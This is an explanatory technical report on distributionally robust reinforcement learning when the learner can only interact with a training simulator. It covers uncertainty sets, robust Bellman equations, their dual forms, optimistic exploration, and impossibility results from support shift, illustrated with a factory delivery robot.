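# Exploration and exploitation in distributionally robust reinforcement learning with access only to the training environment

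## Learning in one environment and being judged on the worst of many

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its choice of actions by trial and error in an environment that returns a reward for each action. In distributionally robust reinforcement learning, the learner practises in one environment, the training environment, but its policy is judged by the reward it would earn in the worst of a set of environments centred on that one.

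Engineers might train a wheeled robot to deliver parts around a factory in a physics simulator, because crashes there do no damage, but they have to guess the friction of the factory floor. If the real floor is slicker, the wheels slip more often than they did in simulation, and a route that looked quick can end in a gutter. Roboticists call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap. According to Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, healthcare, inventory control and autonomous driving have similar trouble because collecting data in the target setting is costly or even infeasible. The engineers could try to measure the floor better, or they could take the robust approach, which is to decide in advance how far the real floor might differ from the simulated one and then look for the policy that does best on the worst floor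 within that distance.

### From the ordinary problem to the robust one

The standard model of such tasks is the episodic Markov decision process. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) defines it with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At step h the learner observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1. The next state is a random draw from a distribution P_h(· | s, a), which depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. A policy π prescribes an action for every state and step. Its value V(π) is the expected total reward of an episode that follows π from the starting state.

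If the transition probabilities are known, finding the best policy is a matter of working backwards from the last step. Write V_h(s) for the largest expected reward still obtainable from state s at step h, and Q_h(s, a) for the same quantity when the learner must take action a first. With V_{H+1} = 0, the Bellman equation gives

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′),  V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a),

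and the best policy takes a maximising action everywhere.

The robust version replaces each distribution P_h(· | s, a) with a set of distributions around it, called the uncertainty set. A common choice is every distribution q over next states within a total variation radius ρ of the training distribution, so that ½ Σ_s′ |q(s′) − P_h(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ρ. This allows up to ρ of the probability to move from some next states to others. The robust value V^ρ(π) is the lowest expected total reward of π over all environments whose transition distributions lie in these sets, and the optimal robust policy has the highest robust value.

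The two criteria can disagree about a single decision. Suppose the robot can take a wet ramp or a dry corridor. In the simulator, the ramp leads to the loading bay with probability 0.6, where the rest of the episode is worth 10, and to the gutter with probability 0.4, where it is worth 0. The corridor always leads to a side door worth 5.8. The ramp has the higher ordinary value, 6.0 against 5.8. If ρ is 0.1 for this step only, the worst shift moves 0.1 of the probability to the gutter on either route. This lowers the ramp's value to 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 and the corridor's to 0.9 × 5.8 = 5.22. The robust choice is therefore the corridor, and its robust value depends on the gutter even though the corridor never leads there in training.

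Engineers choose the radius ρ of the uncertainty set to represent a difference between the simulator and the factory floor that cannot be measured in simulation. Unlike a confidence interval, which reflects statistical uncertainty about the simulator, the set does not shrink as the learner collects more simulator data.

### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

In the example, the worst shift on the ramp did not restrict the worst shift in the corridor. This independence is called rectangularity. Each state and action (and, in episodes, each step) has its own uncertainty set, and the set for the whole environment contains every combination of choices from these sets. This is a strong assumption, because a real floor has one friction coefficient, or a few, and a change in it alters all transitions together. A rectangular set also contains environments in which the same spot is slick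 under one action and sticky under another. A policy that guards against all of these may be more cautious than the physics requires.

Researchers accept the extra caution because, without rectangularity, even computing the robust value of one given policy is hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) restates the result that deciding whether this worst-case value exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is a convex polyhedron, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that when uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs and the horizon is infinite, there is an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomisation. In episodes of fixed length, the policy may also depend on the step.

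The key theorem goes back to Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a technical report whose journal version, Iyengar (2005), is the usual reference. Iyengar attached a set of distributions to each state-action pair and proved that, under rectangularity, the main results of dynamic programming carry over to the worst case. Nilim and El Ghaoui published a closely related treatment in the same year, and the idea of planning with uncertain transition probabilities is older still: He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, trace it to Satia and Lave in 1973. What carries over is, above all, the backward recursion. In the robust Bellman equation the plain expectation gives way to a minimum:

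Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + min over q in the uncertainty set at (s, a, h) of Σ_s′ q(s′) · V_{h+1}(s′),  V_h(s) = max_a Q_h(s, a).

Rectangularity allows the minimum to be taken inside the recursion. The choice of q at one state, action and step does not restrict any other choice, so the later values can already be at their worst when the recursion reaches an earlier step. One large minimisation over environments therefore splits into many small ones. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats the problem as a game between the decision maker and an adversary who sets the transition probabilities. For common distances, a dual form turns each small minimisation into a formula that uses only expectations under the training environment.

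### Exploration, exploitation and optimism

All this assumes that the learner knows the training environment's transition probabilities. If it does not, it has to estimate them from experience. In each episode, it can then exploit, which means following the policy that looks best on current estimates, or explore, which means trying actions it knows little about in the hope of finding something better.

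A learner that only exploits can settle permanently on a poor policy. The popular ε-greedy rule, which adds random actions, fixes this in principle but can take exponentially long. Jin and colleagues show why with an example that works like a combination lock. At each of the first H/2 steps of an H-step episode, only one of the A actions keeps the learner on the path to the reward, and any other action takes it off the path for the rest of the episode. A learner whose estimates start at zero learns nothing until it happens to perform the full sequence, which has probability at most A^(−H/2) per episode. With four actions and twenty steps, that is less than one in a million.

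Most algorithms with good guarantees follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner gives each action the highest value that is plausible given the data and acts as if that value were true. The standard example is UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), from *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017). Before each episode, UCBVI estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies. It then runs the Bellman recursion backwards on these estimates, adding an exploration bonus to every Q-value and capping the result at H. State-action pairs it has never tried get the value H. It follows the policy that is best under these inflated values for one episode, then adds that episode to the data. In the simpler of its two versions, the bonus is 7HL/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried the pair and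 L is a logarithmic factor.

The measure of success is regret, the sum over K episodes of the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy used. The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, the inflated value is never below the true optimum. The loss in an episode is therefore at most the inflated value minus the policy's true value, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses along the path. A policy with a large loss must be visiting pairs with large bonuses, and each visit shrinks them. Over K episodes the learner takes HK steps among SA pairs. The sum of the 1/√N terms is largest when the visits are spread evenly, when it is about 2√(SAHK). Multiplying by the factor H in the bonus gives regret of order H^1.5 · √(SAK), which is the leading term of the first theorem in Azar and colleagues, apart from logarithms. Their second version sets the bonus by the estimated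 variance of the next state's value and reduces the leading term to H√(SAK).

Because the total regret grows like √K, the average regret per episode tends to zero. Online-to-batch conversion then yields a good policy by picking one of the K policies at random. The expected gap between this policy and the optimum is the regret divided by K. Gaps are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the gap is at most three times that average with probability at least 2/3. If K is large enough that regret/K is at most ε/3, the chosen policy is within ε of the optimum with at least that probability.

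For regret of order H√(SAK), this means about H²SA/ε² episodes. Later papers usually quote H³SA/ε² for UCBVI because they use a different model. Azar and colleagues assume the same transition probabilities at every step, while most of the robust literature allows them to differ between steps. Jin and colleagues point out that this adds a factor of √H to the regret, which adds a factor of H to the number of episodes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that H³SA/ε² is the best possible order in that case. Their modified algorithm attains it for every K, while UCBVI attains it only once K is large.

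### Where the data come from

Zhang and colleagues add that the same order is also the best possible for a learner with a generative model, which makes data far easier to get by returning a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. So in the ordinary problem, having to explore raises the amount of data needed by at most constant and logarithmic factors. In the robust problem, by contrast, whether learning is possible at all depends on the source of the data.

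With a generative model, the learner does not need to explore, because it can query every state-action pair equally often, including pairs in states that the training environment would never reach. For uncertainty sets in total variation distance and discounted rewards, Lu and colleagues cite a rate of order min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SA/ε² samples, where H now stands for the effective horizon. A larger radius ρ does not increase this number. Jin and colleagues use "simulator" to mean a generative model, whereas Lu and colleagues use it only for a human-made training environment. A factory simulator that engineers can reset to any configuration is both, but one that always starts the robot at the charging dock is only a training environment.

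With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot choose which data to collect. It must learn from trajectories that have already been recorded, usually by running some policy in the training environment. Guarantees in this setting assume coverage, meaning that the data contain enough samples of the states that matter in deployment. The number of samples required grows with a coefficient that measures how poor the coverage is. These guarantees describe what a learner could achieve with a good dataset, but they leave open how to collect one.

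The third possibility, interaction, lies between these two. The learner chooses its actions, but it can reach a state only by a path that exists in the training environment. This is closest to how engineers train robots in practice, and until recently it had the least theory behind it. Lu and colleagues observe that earlier work on interactive robust learning assumed access to policies that already explore well, though finding such policies is the hard part. They prove that without such policies or further conditions on the environment, the problem is intractable in general, because the worst case can depend on states that the learner never sees in training.

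### The protocol and its score

In the interactive protocol, the learner knows the states, the actions, the length of an episode and the shape and radius of the uncertainty set, but not the transition probabilities at its centre. At the start of episode k, it uses data from the previous k − 1 episodes to choose a policy π_k. It then follows π_k for H steps in the training environment and adds each state, action, reward and next state to its data. After K episodes, it outputs a policy. It never acts in any other member of the uncertainty set.

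Two measures of performance are in use. The sample complexity is the smallest number of episodes after which the output policy is within ε of the best robust value. (Studies with generative models or fixed datasets count single samples instead, which matters when comparing rates.) The robust regret adds up the shortfalls along the way:

Regret(K) = Σ_k [V^ρ(π⋆) − V^ρ(π_k)],

where π⋆ is the optimal robust policy and k runs from 1 to K.

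Online-to-batch conversion works here as before, because the argument needs only gaps that are never negative, and the algorithm of Lu and colleagues ends by returning one of its K policies at random. A learner can do slightly better by deploying the mixture itself, drawing one of the K policies afresh for each run, as in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019). The worst case is then a single environment for all K policies instead of a separate one for each. The minimum of an average is never lower than the average of the minima, so the mixture's robust value falls short of the optimum by at most Regret(K)/K.

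The conversion also works in the other direction, but it gives a weaker regret bound. Suppose a learner uses its first episodes to find an ε-optimal policy and then repeats that policy for the rest of the K episodes. Ignoring other factors, its regret is of order 1/ε² in the first phase and at most εK in the second. Choosing ε to balance the two gives regret of order K^(2/3), which is worse than √K.

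### What is odd about robust regret

In ordinary reinforcement learning, regret concerns rewards that the learner collects. The total reward of an episode is a noisy but unbiased measurement of the policy's value, so an engineer can watch the learning curve rise. Robust regret can't be observed this way, because each term compares two worst-case values and the learner never runs either policy in its worst-case environment. Since the training environment belongs to the uncertainty set, a policy's average reward in training estimates only an upper bound on its robust value. The learner must infer the robust value by estimating the transition probabilities and solving the robust Bellman equation with those estimates.

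The reward earned in training does not count toward the score. A robot that takes the wet ramp in all 1,000 episodes earns the most reward the simulator offers at that decision, so it has no ordinary regret, but its robust regret is 1,000 × 0.22 = 220. A robot that always takes the corridor gives up about 200 units of reward in the simulator but has no robust regret.

Exploiting in this setting therefore means choosing the policy that looks best in the worst case, even if it is visibly mediocre in training. Exploring means trying actions whose robust value the data leave uncertain. Such a trial can add to robust regret, but only because the policy used in that episode might have done badly in some other environment. Counting this regret during simulated training would make sense if each π_k were deployed as soon as the learner chose it, or if training might stop without warning. For a robot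 that stays in its simulator until training ends, sample complexity is the more natural measure, and robust regret is useful mainly because optimistic algorithms let one bound it. Lu and colleagues present robust regret in much the same way, as a second metric tied to sample complexity.

Exploration must also supply different information. In an ordinary problem, a state that is very hard to reach has little effect on the value of any policy, so the learner doesn't need to know much about it. But, as He and colleagues point out, the same state may be common after the dynamics shift, and the policy then has to act well there even though the learner has almost no experience of it.

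The word "robust" is also used for learning from corrupted data, where an adversary alters some of the rewards or transitions that the learner observes. The goal there is a good policy for the original, unaltered environment, and the difficulty is that some of the data are false. In distributionally robust learning, every transition is sampled from the training environment and recorded accurately, so with enough visits the learner can estimate the transition probabilities as closely as it likes. The difficulty is that the policy is later used in an environment that none of the data came from. Discarding suspicious observations would not help the delivery robot, because its training data correctly reflected the simulator's friction.

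## How the worst case is computed from training data

The robust Bellman equation takes a minimum over infinitely many distributions, but the learner has samples from only one of them, the training distribution at the centre of the uncertainty set. The learner can still estimate this minimum by using a dual form, which needs only expectations under the training distribution. The way distance between distributions is measured affects the details of the dual form and whether the worst case can include a next state that the training environment never produces.

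### Three distances

Fix one state, action and step. Let P be the training distribution over next states, q any other distribution, and V(s′) the robust value of next state s′. Total variation (TV) distance, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-square divergence are all f-divergences, which means that they share the form

D(q ‖ P) = Σ_s′ P(s′) · f(q(s′) / P(s′)).

The ratio inside f is the factor by which q raises or lowers the probability of a next state, and f sets the cost of that change. He and colleagues use these three choices:

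- TV: f(t) = ½|t − 1|, so D = ½ Σ |q(s′) − P(s′)|
- KL: f(t) = t ln t, so D = Σ q(s′) ln(q(s′) / P(s′))
- chi-square: f(t) = (t − 1)², so D = Σ (q(s′) − P(s′))² / P(s′)

In each case the uncertainty set contains every q with D(q ‖ P) ≤ ρ.

The three functions differ most when t is large. If the adversary gives probability x to a next state whose training probability p is tiny, this adds p · f(x/p) to the divergence, which equals x · f(t)/t with t = x/p. As p shrinks towards zero, f(t)/t tends to ½ for TV, so the amount added stays finite. For KL, f(t)/t grows like ln t, and for chi-square it grows like t, so the amount added has no upper limit. A TV set of any positive radius therefore contains environments with transitions that never occur in training. In a KL or chi-square set, every environment gives probability zero to any next state that has probability zero in training.

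In the factory example, the dry corridor always leads to the side door in training. Under a KL or chi-square set of any radius, it still does so in the worst case, so the corridor keeps its full value of 5.8. Engineers who suspect that the simulator leaves out whole kinds of accident need the TV uncertainty set. If they trust its list of possible outcomes and doubt only the frequencies, a KL or chi-square set is enough.

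### The dual form for total variation

For a TV set and values between 0 and H, the lowest expected next-state value is

max over η in [0, H] of { η − E_P[(η − V)₊] − ρ · (η − min_s V(s))₊ },

where E_P is the expectation under the training distribution and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The variable η is a cut-off on the next-state values. The first two terms together equal E_P[min(V, η)], the training expectation with every value above η lowered to η. The third term is the further loss when probability ρ drops from the cut-off to the lowest value of any state.

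No choice of η overstates the worst case. Capping values at η can only lower an expectation, so the expected value under q is at least the expectation of min(V, η) under q. The capped values lie between min V and η, and q differs from P by at most ρ of the probability, so replacing P with q lowers the expectation of min(V, η) by at most ρ · (η − min V). The bound is exact when the training distribution puts probability ρ on values above η.

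Suppose an action in training leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and a state worth 4 with probability 0.3. A third state is worth 0 and has training probability 0. The training expectation is 8.2. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the best state to the unseen one, which lowers the expectation to 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2. The dual form gives the same value at η = 10, where E_P[(10 − V)₊] = 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and ρ · (10 − 0) = 1, so the result is 10 − 1.8 − 1 = 7.2. No other η gives more, because the expression rises with slope 0.6 between 4 and 10 and falls with slope 0.1 above 10.

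The minimum in the dual form is taken over all states, including those that training never reaches. If the third state were excluded, the adversary could only move 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 4, and the result would be 7.6. Lu et al. note that earlier papers defined TV distance as an f-divergence, which strictly requires q to put no probability where P has none. They drop this requirement and prove that the dual form still holds. Their proof mixes P with a small share of the uniform distribution so that every state has positive probability, applies the known result, and then lets that share go to zero. He et al. include the requirement in their definition, but their dual form takes the minimum over all states, which matches the definition without it.

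A second discrepancy is a factor of two in the radius. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) uses f(t) = |t − 1| for TV, so its radius σ equals 2ρ and its dual form has σ/2 in place of the ρ above. He and colleagues report that Lu and colleagues took their dual form from a paper with the other convention, so it was off by a factor of ½. The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper has the correct factor. In the example, the error would give 7.7 instead of 7.2.

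A program can find the TV minimum without searching for η. The method of He and colleagues sorts the states by value and moves ρ of the probability from the top of the list to the bottom. The dual form is more useful for analysis because it separates the term that data can improve from the one they cannot. The term E_P[(η − V)₊] is an expectation under P, so the learner can estimate it from the next states it has observed after taking the action. The last term does not contain P. It depends on the radius and on the lowest value of any state, and further trials of this action do not help determine that value. If the robot has never entered the lowest-valued state, it has no data on how much the best action there would achieve, and the state's value depends on that. Lu and colleagues use this lack of data to prove, with a two-state environment, that learning can be impossible.

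### The dual forms for KL and chi-square

For a KL set, the lowest expected next-state value is

max over ν in [0, H/ρ] of { −ν ln E_P[exp(−V/ν)] − νρ }.

Here ν is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of divergence. For a given ν, the adversary's best choice is q(s′) proportional to P(s′) · exp(−V(s′)/ν), which shifts probability towards low values, more steeply when ν is small. Subtracting νρ offsets the penalty on a divergence of ρ, which the set allows. At ν = 0, the expression is defined as its limit, the lowest value among next states with positive training probability. The upper limit on ν holds because the first term is at most H and the worst-case value cannot be negative, so νρ can be at most H.

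In the example with ρ = 0.1, the best ν is about 6.6. The probability of the state worth 4 rises from 0.3 to about 0.51, and the expected value falls from 8.2 to about 6.9. The state worth 0 has no effect because its training probability is zero, which removes its term from the expectation.

For a chi-square set, the corresponding form is

max over λ of { E_P[V − λ] − √(ρ · Var_P(V − λ)) },

where Var_P is the variance under the training distribution and λ assigns each next state a number between 0 and H. With λ = 0, this is the training mean minus √ρ standard deviations. In the example it equals 8.2 − √(0.1 × 7.56), or about 7.3. Both the mean and the variance give zero weight to next states with training probability zero, so the unseen state drops out here too.

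λ is needed when the radius is so large that the adversary would otherwise have to give good states a negative probability. At ρ = 3, the formula with λ = 0 returns about 3.4, which is less than the worst value the action can lead to. Setting λ to 6 for the state worth 10 makes both adjusted values equal to 4, so the variance is zero and the formula correctly returns 4. Ghosh and colleagues print a chi-square form with a single number η in place of λ. It cannot be right as printed, because η = 0 returns the plain training mean. They cite He and colleagues for the proof, but He and colleagues prove the form given here.

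### How far a rare state can rise

At ρ = 0.1, the worst case in the example was lower under KL (6.9) than under TV (7.2), although only TV lets the adversary put probability on the state worth 0. This is possible because the same ρ allows different amounts of change under different distances. To compare them more directly, consider a single bad next state with training probability p and the highest probability each set allows it. Under TV, this limit is p + ρ, capped at 1. Under KL and chi-square, the adversary raises this probability the most by shrinking all the others by the same factor. The chi-square limit is p + √(ρp(1 − p)), also capped at 1. The KL limit is the larger solution x of x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) = ρ. The following figures for ρ = 0.1 were calculated from these formulas for this report and are not results from the papers.

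| Training probability p | TV | KL | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

TV is the most restrictive of the three for an even split but by far the most permissive for rare states, because it adds the same 0.1 whether training reaches the state often or never.

The third row bears on a disagreement about rarely visited states. Ghosh and colleagues write that these states are a problem for TV sets but not for KL and chi-square sets, while He and colleagues hold that they are a problem for all three. The arithmetic supports He and colleagues, at least for KL. A next state that occurs once in a million trials in training can occur about once in 84 under the KL set. If that state is worth 10 less than the alternatives, the shift lowers the expected value by about 0.12. Under the chi-square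 set, the reduction is only about 0.003 in a single step. Strictly, KL and chi-square sets avoid the problem only for next states that have probability zero in training.

KL also makes the calculation sensitive to errors in the estimate of P. A learner that tries an action 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing a one-in-a-million outcome, in which case it estimates p as 0. This hardly matters under TV, since the highest possible probability is 0.1 either way. Under KL, the estimated worst-case probability of the outcome is 0, but the correct value is 0.012. He and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every positive transition probability exceeds some constant. The constant appears in the denominator of their error bound because their proof divides the error in each estimated probability by the true probability. Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee for KL similarly weakens as the smallest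 positive transition probability shrinks.

### A penalty in place of a limit

Finding the best ν or λ for every state, action and step is slow, and an algorithm may have to repeat it in every episode. The regularised version of the problem avoids some of this work. It lets the adversary choose any distribution but charges for the distance from training, so that the minimum in the robust Bellman equation becomes

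min over all q of { Σ_s′ q(s′) V(s′) + β · D(q ‖ P) }.

The weight β is the penalty per unit of distance. A larger β penalises departures from training more heavily and makes the resulting policy less cautious, the opposite effect to increasing ρ. He et al. call this formulation a regularised robust Markov decision process, and other papers call it penalised or soft robust.

Under TV, moving one unit of probability from a next state to the worst state costs β and lowers the expected value by V(s′) − min V. The adversary therefore moves all the probability of every next state whose value exceeds min V + β, and none of the rest. The minimum is

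E_P[min(V, min_s V(s) + β)],

the training expectation with all values capped at β above the lowest. In the example with β = 5, the cap lowers the best state from 10 to 5 and the result is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7. With β = 10 or more, the cap has no effect and the result is the ordinary 8.2. He and colleagues obtain the non-robust baseline for their experiments in this way, by setting β to 10,000.

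Under KL, the minimum is −β ln E_P[exp(−V/β)], which is the first term of the earlier dual form with β in place of ν. With a hard limit, the learner has to search for the ν at which the worst-case distribution's divergence from P is exactly ρ. Here β is given in advance, so the learner doesn't need to search. Chi-square still requires an optimisation. Its regularised form is the maximum over λ of E_P[V − λ] − Var_P(V − λ)/(4β), where λ is needed to rule out negative probabilities.

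A regularised value includes the penalty, so it is not the expected reward in any particular environment. With β equal to 6.6 in the KL example, the adversary picks the same distribution as under the hard limit of 0.1, but the regularised value is about 7.6 instead of 6.9. This value guarantees that, for any q, the expected next-state value is at least 7.6 minus 6.6 times the divergence of q from training, so the guarantee weakens as q moves further from training. The regularised form suits engineers who cannot say how far the factory floor might differ from the simulator but can say how quickly performance may decline as the difference grows.

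The TV formula still contains the lowest value over all states. Regularisation reduces the computation but does not supply the missing information about states the learner has never visited.

### Why robust values stay close together under total variation

In an ordinary problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two states can differ by as much as H. Lu and colleagues prove that with a TV uncertainty set, the robust values of two states under any policy differ by at most min(H, 1/ρ) at any step. They adapt this result from earlier work by Shi and colleagues on discounted rewards.

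The proof works backwards from the last step, where values differ by at most 1 because only one reward remains. At any earlier step, the adversary has the option of keeping a share 1 − ρ of the training distribution and sending the remaining ρ to the state with the lowest value. Even the best state and action can therefore be worth no more than

1 + (1 − ρ) · max V + ρ · min V,

where V refers to the following step. The worst state and action are worth at least min V, since rewards are never negative. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap at this step is at most 1 plus (1 − ρ) times the gap at the next. With n steps left, the gap is therefore at most

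1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + … + (1 − ρ)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − ρ)^n) / ρ,

which never exceeds n or 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and 100 steps left, robust values differ by less than 10, where ordinary values could differ by 100. A good position is worth little more than a bad one because the adversary can end the advantage with probability 0.1 at every step.

The narrower range makes estimation easier because the values of the observed next states vary less. It also helps explain the factor min{H, 1/ρ} in the sample requirement for TV sets with a generative model.

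No such bound holds for KL or chi-square. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves in training, and one gives reward 1 per step while the other gives 0. The KL and chi-square sets contain no environment in which the learner can move between them, so their robust values differ by the full H at any radius. A TV set contains such environments. This brings the values closer together, but it also makes the value of the first state depend on the second, even if the learner always starts in the first and never visits the second in training.

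## Why exploration can fail however clever it is

Exploration supplies data about a state only if some sequence of actions leads to it. Lu and colleagues base their impossibility proof on an example with two states, two actions and episodes of three steps, in which no sequence of actions reaches one of the states during training.

### Two problems that look the same in training

The good state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the bad state gives 0. Each episode starts in the good state, and in training both actions keep the learner there. From the bad state at step 2, one action leads back to the good state with probability p, the other with a smaller probability q. The example has two versions, which differ only in which action is better. In the factory, the bad state could be the gutter, and the two actions could be reversing and driving forward. The simulator never puts the robot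 in the gutter, so the robot cannot learn which action is more likely to get it out.

The uncertainty set is a TV set of radius ρ. Take ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, and work backwards with the robust Bellman equation. At step 3, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. At step 2, the adversary moves 0.1 of the probability from the good state to the bad one, whatever the learner does. The good state is then worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The bad state is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with the right action and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 with the wrong one. At step 1, the adversary again sends the learner to the bad state with probability 0.1, so the robust value of a policy is

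- 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 if it takes the right action in the bad state
- 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.72 if it takes the wrong one.

The difference of 0.07 equals ρ(p − q), where ρ is the probability that the learner ends up in the bad state in the worst case and p − q is the loss from acting wrongly there.

In training, the learner sees the good state and a reward of 1 at each of the three steps, whatever the version or policy. So its choice for the bad state may be random, but it can't depend on the version. If its policy in some episode takes the first action there with probability x, its expected loss is 0.07 × (1 − x) in the version where that action is right and 0.07 × x in the other. These losses average 0.035 for every x. Over 1,000 episodes the average is 35, so the learner's expected regret is at least 35 in one of the versions. Always taking the first action gives a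 regret of 0 in one version and 70 in the other. Tossing a coin gives 35 in both, and no algorithm can guarantee less.

The result also holds if the learner is judged only by the policy it outputs at the end, rather than by its regret during training. That policy doesn't depend on the version either, so in one of the two versions its expected shortfall is at least 0.035, however many episodes the learner trains for. In a workshop version of their paper, Lu and colleagues call the general problem intractable, meaning that in some environments no finite number of interactive samples is enough to learn a nearly optimal robust policy.

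Lu and colleagues require the radius ρ to be at most q, which keeps the formula simple. If ρ is larger, the wrong action has a worst-case value of 0 and the right one p − ρ, so the loss from a mistake is ρ(p − ρ). In the example, this loss rises to about 0.2 at ρ = 0.45 and then falls to zero at ρ = 0.9, where the adversary can block both ways out of the bad state and the learner's choice between them no longer matters.

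### How the loss grows with the length of an episode

An average loss of 0.035 is small next to a robust value of 2.79, but longer episodes can contain many such losses. Lu and colleagues join H copies of the example into one episode of 3H steps. At the first step of each copy, they change the bad state so that it also pays 1 and leads to the good state with certainty. Both states are then worth the same at the start of a copy, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the state in which the previous copy ends, and the losses add up. Ten copies make an episode of 30 steps with an average loss of 0.35, or 350 over 1,000 episodes.

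For episode length H, the expected regret in at least one version is at least of order ρHK. No policy can lose more than H per episode, so for a fixed radius ρ this is the worst possible growth in both H and K. When ρ = 0, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner never enters the bad state, so its ignorance adds no regret.

### Why optimism does not help

Exploration bonuses would solve the combination lock described earlier, because they draw the learner to untried actions. In the two-state example, the untried actions are in the bad state. Their bonuses raise that state's estimated value, but the learner still cannot reach it, because neither action leads there in training.

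The algorithm of He and colleagues, for instance, adds a bonus to each estimated robust Q-value and caps the result at the number of steps left. Without data on the bad state, it gives both actions there the capped value, which makes the bad state look as valuable as the good one. Its estimate of the robust value at the start stays at 3 forever, although the true optimum is 2.79. The two actions in the bad state also stay tied, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines whether the policy loses 0.07 per episode or nothing.

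The regret argument for UCBVI relies on the learner's visits to shrink the bonuses that bound its loss. This fails in the robust problem because those bonuses lie along a path in the worst-case environment, while the visits happen in training. Here the worst-case path goes through the bad state at step 2 with probability 0.1, so every episode adds a tenth of that state's bonus to the bound on the loss, and the bonus never shrinks.

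Lu and colleagues use the term "curse of support shift" for this mismatch, in which the worst-case environment reaches states that the training environment rarely or never reaches. He and colleagues call the same difficulty an information deficit, meaning a lack of training data about states that matter after the shift. Support shift is harmless if the learner's choice of action in the new states doesn't matter. If p equaled q, for example, the worst case would still send the learner to the bad state, but both actions there would be equally good. Lu and colleagues show that learning is possible under the vanishing minimal value assumption, which also makes the choice in the lowest-valued state irrelevant.

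The missing data also matter less in the states that the learner can reach. If ρ is the same for every state and action, the TV adversary in effect moves probability ρ from the highest-valued possible next states to the lowest-valued state, whichever action the learner takes. This adds the same amount, ρ · min V, to every Q-value at that step. A learner that does not know min V cannot calculate its robust value, but it can still rank the actions in the states it knows. The unavoidable loss comes from how it acts after the worst case takes it to an unfamiliar state.

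### When the bad state is possible but very rare

Exploration can fail even when the training environment can reach every state. In a variant of the example, Lu and colleagues let the good state lead to the bad one with a small probability such as 2^(−H), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With three steps, this probability is one in eight, and the learner would soon have the data it needs. The variant is hard when episodes are long, because the transition is then very rare.

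In the chain of ten copies, H is 30 and 2^(−30) is about one in a billion. The chance that an episode visits the bad state at any of the ten steps where the choice of action matters is about one in 100 million. After a million episodes, the learner still has a 99% chance of having no data on that choice, and until it gets some, its average loss remains about 0.35 per episode. A better algorithm would not shorten the wait, because the environment sets the probability of reaching the bad state, and that probability is the same for both actions. In the combination lock, by contrast, the learner's own random choices make success unlikely, and directed exploration solves that problem.

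The variant gives a weaker result than the original example because the learner eventually reaches the bad state, so its regret need not grow in proportion to K forever. But the number of episodes it needs grows roughly as 2^H, so when episodes are long, it will not reach that state in practice. He et al. measure this kind of rarity with the visitation ratio and use it to construct hard instances.

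The difficulty also arises with KL sets in the variant. A KL adversary cannot make an impossible transition possible, as the original example requires, but with ρ = 0.1 it can raise a transition's probability from one in a billion to about 0.7%.

### The same problem with other sources of data

The original example, which no number of training episodes can solve, is easy with a generative model. The learner draws ten samples of the next state after taking the first action in the bad state at step 2. If at least six of them are the good state, it concludes that the first action is right. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this rule errs less than 1% of the time in either version.

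A fixed dataset works equally well if it contains ten trials of the first action in the bad state at step 2. Such a dataset is hard to get, however, because no policy that starts in the good state can record those trials in the training environment. For TV sets, Lu and colleagues cite a guarantee for fixed datasets that requires on the order of C · H⁴S²A/ε² samples, where C measures how poor the dataset's coverage is. If all the data came from episodes that started in the good state, C would be infinite, and so would the number of samples required.

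Engineers who can reset their simulator can collect the missing data by starting some episodes with the robot already in the gutter. They still have to guess which states might occur in the real factory but don't occur in the simulator.

### A disputed regret bound

The lower bound conflicts with an earlier positive result. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analyses an optimistic algorithm that learns only by interaction. Its main uncertainty set uses TV distance without the factor ½, so its radius is twice the ρ used here. The paper assumes that every transition has positive probability in training (full support) and claims robust regret of order H²S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, which would give an ε-optimal robust policy after about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. The published version, *Online Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (Dong,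 Li and colleagues, 2024), still presents the result as the first regret bound for this problem.

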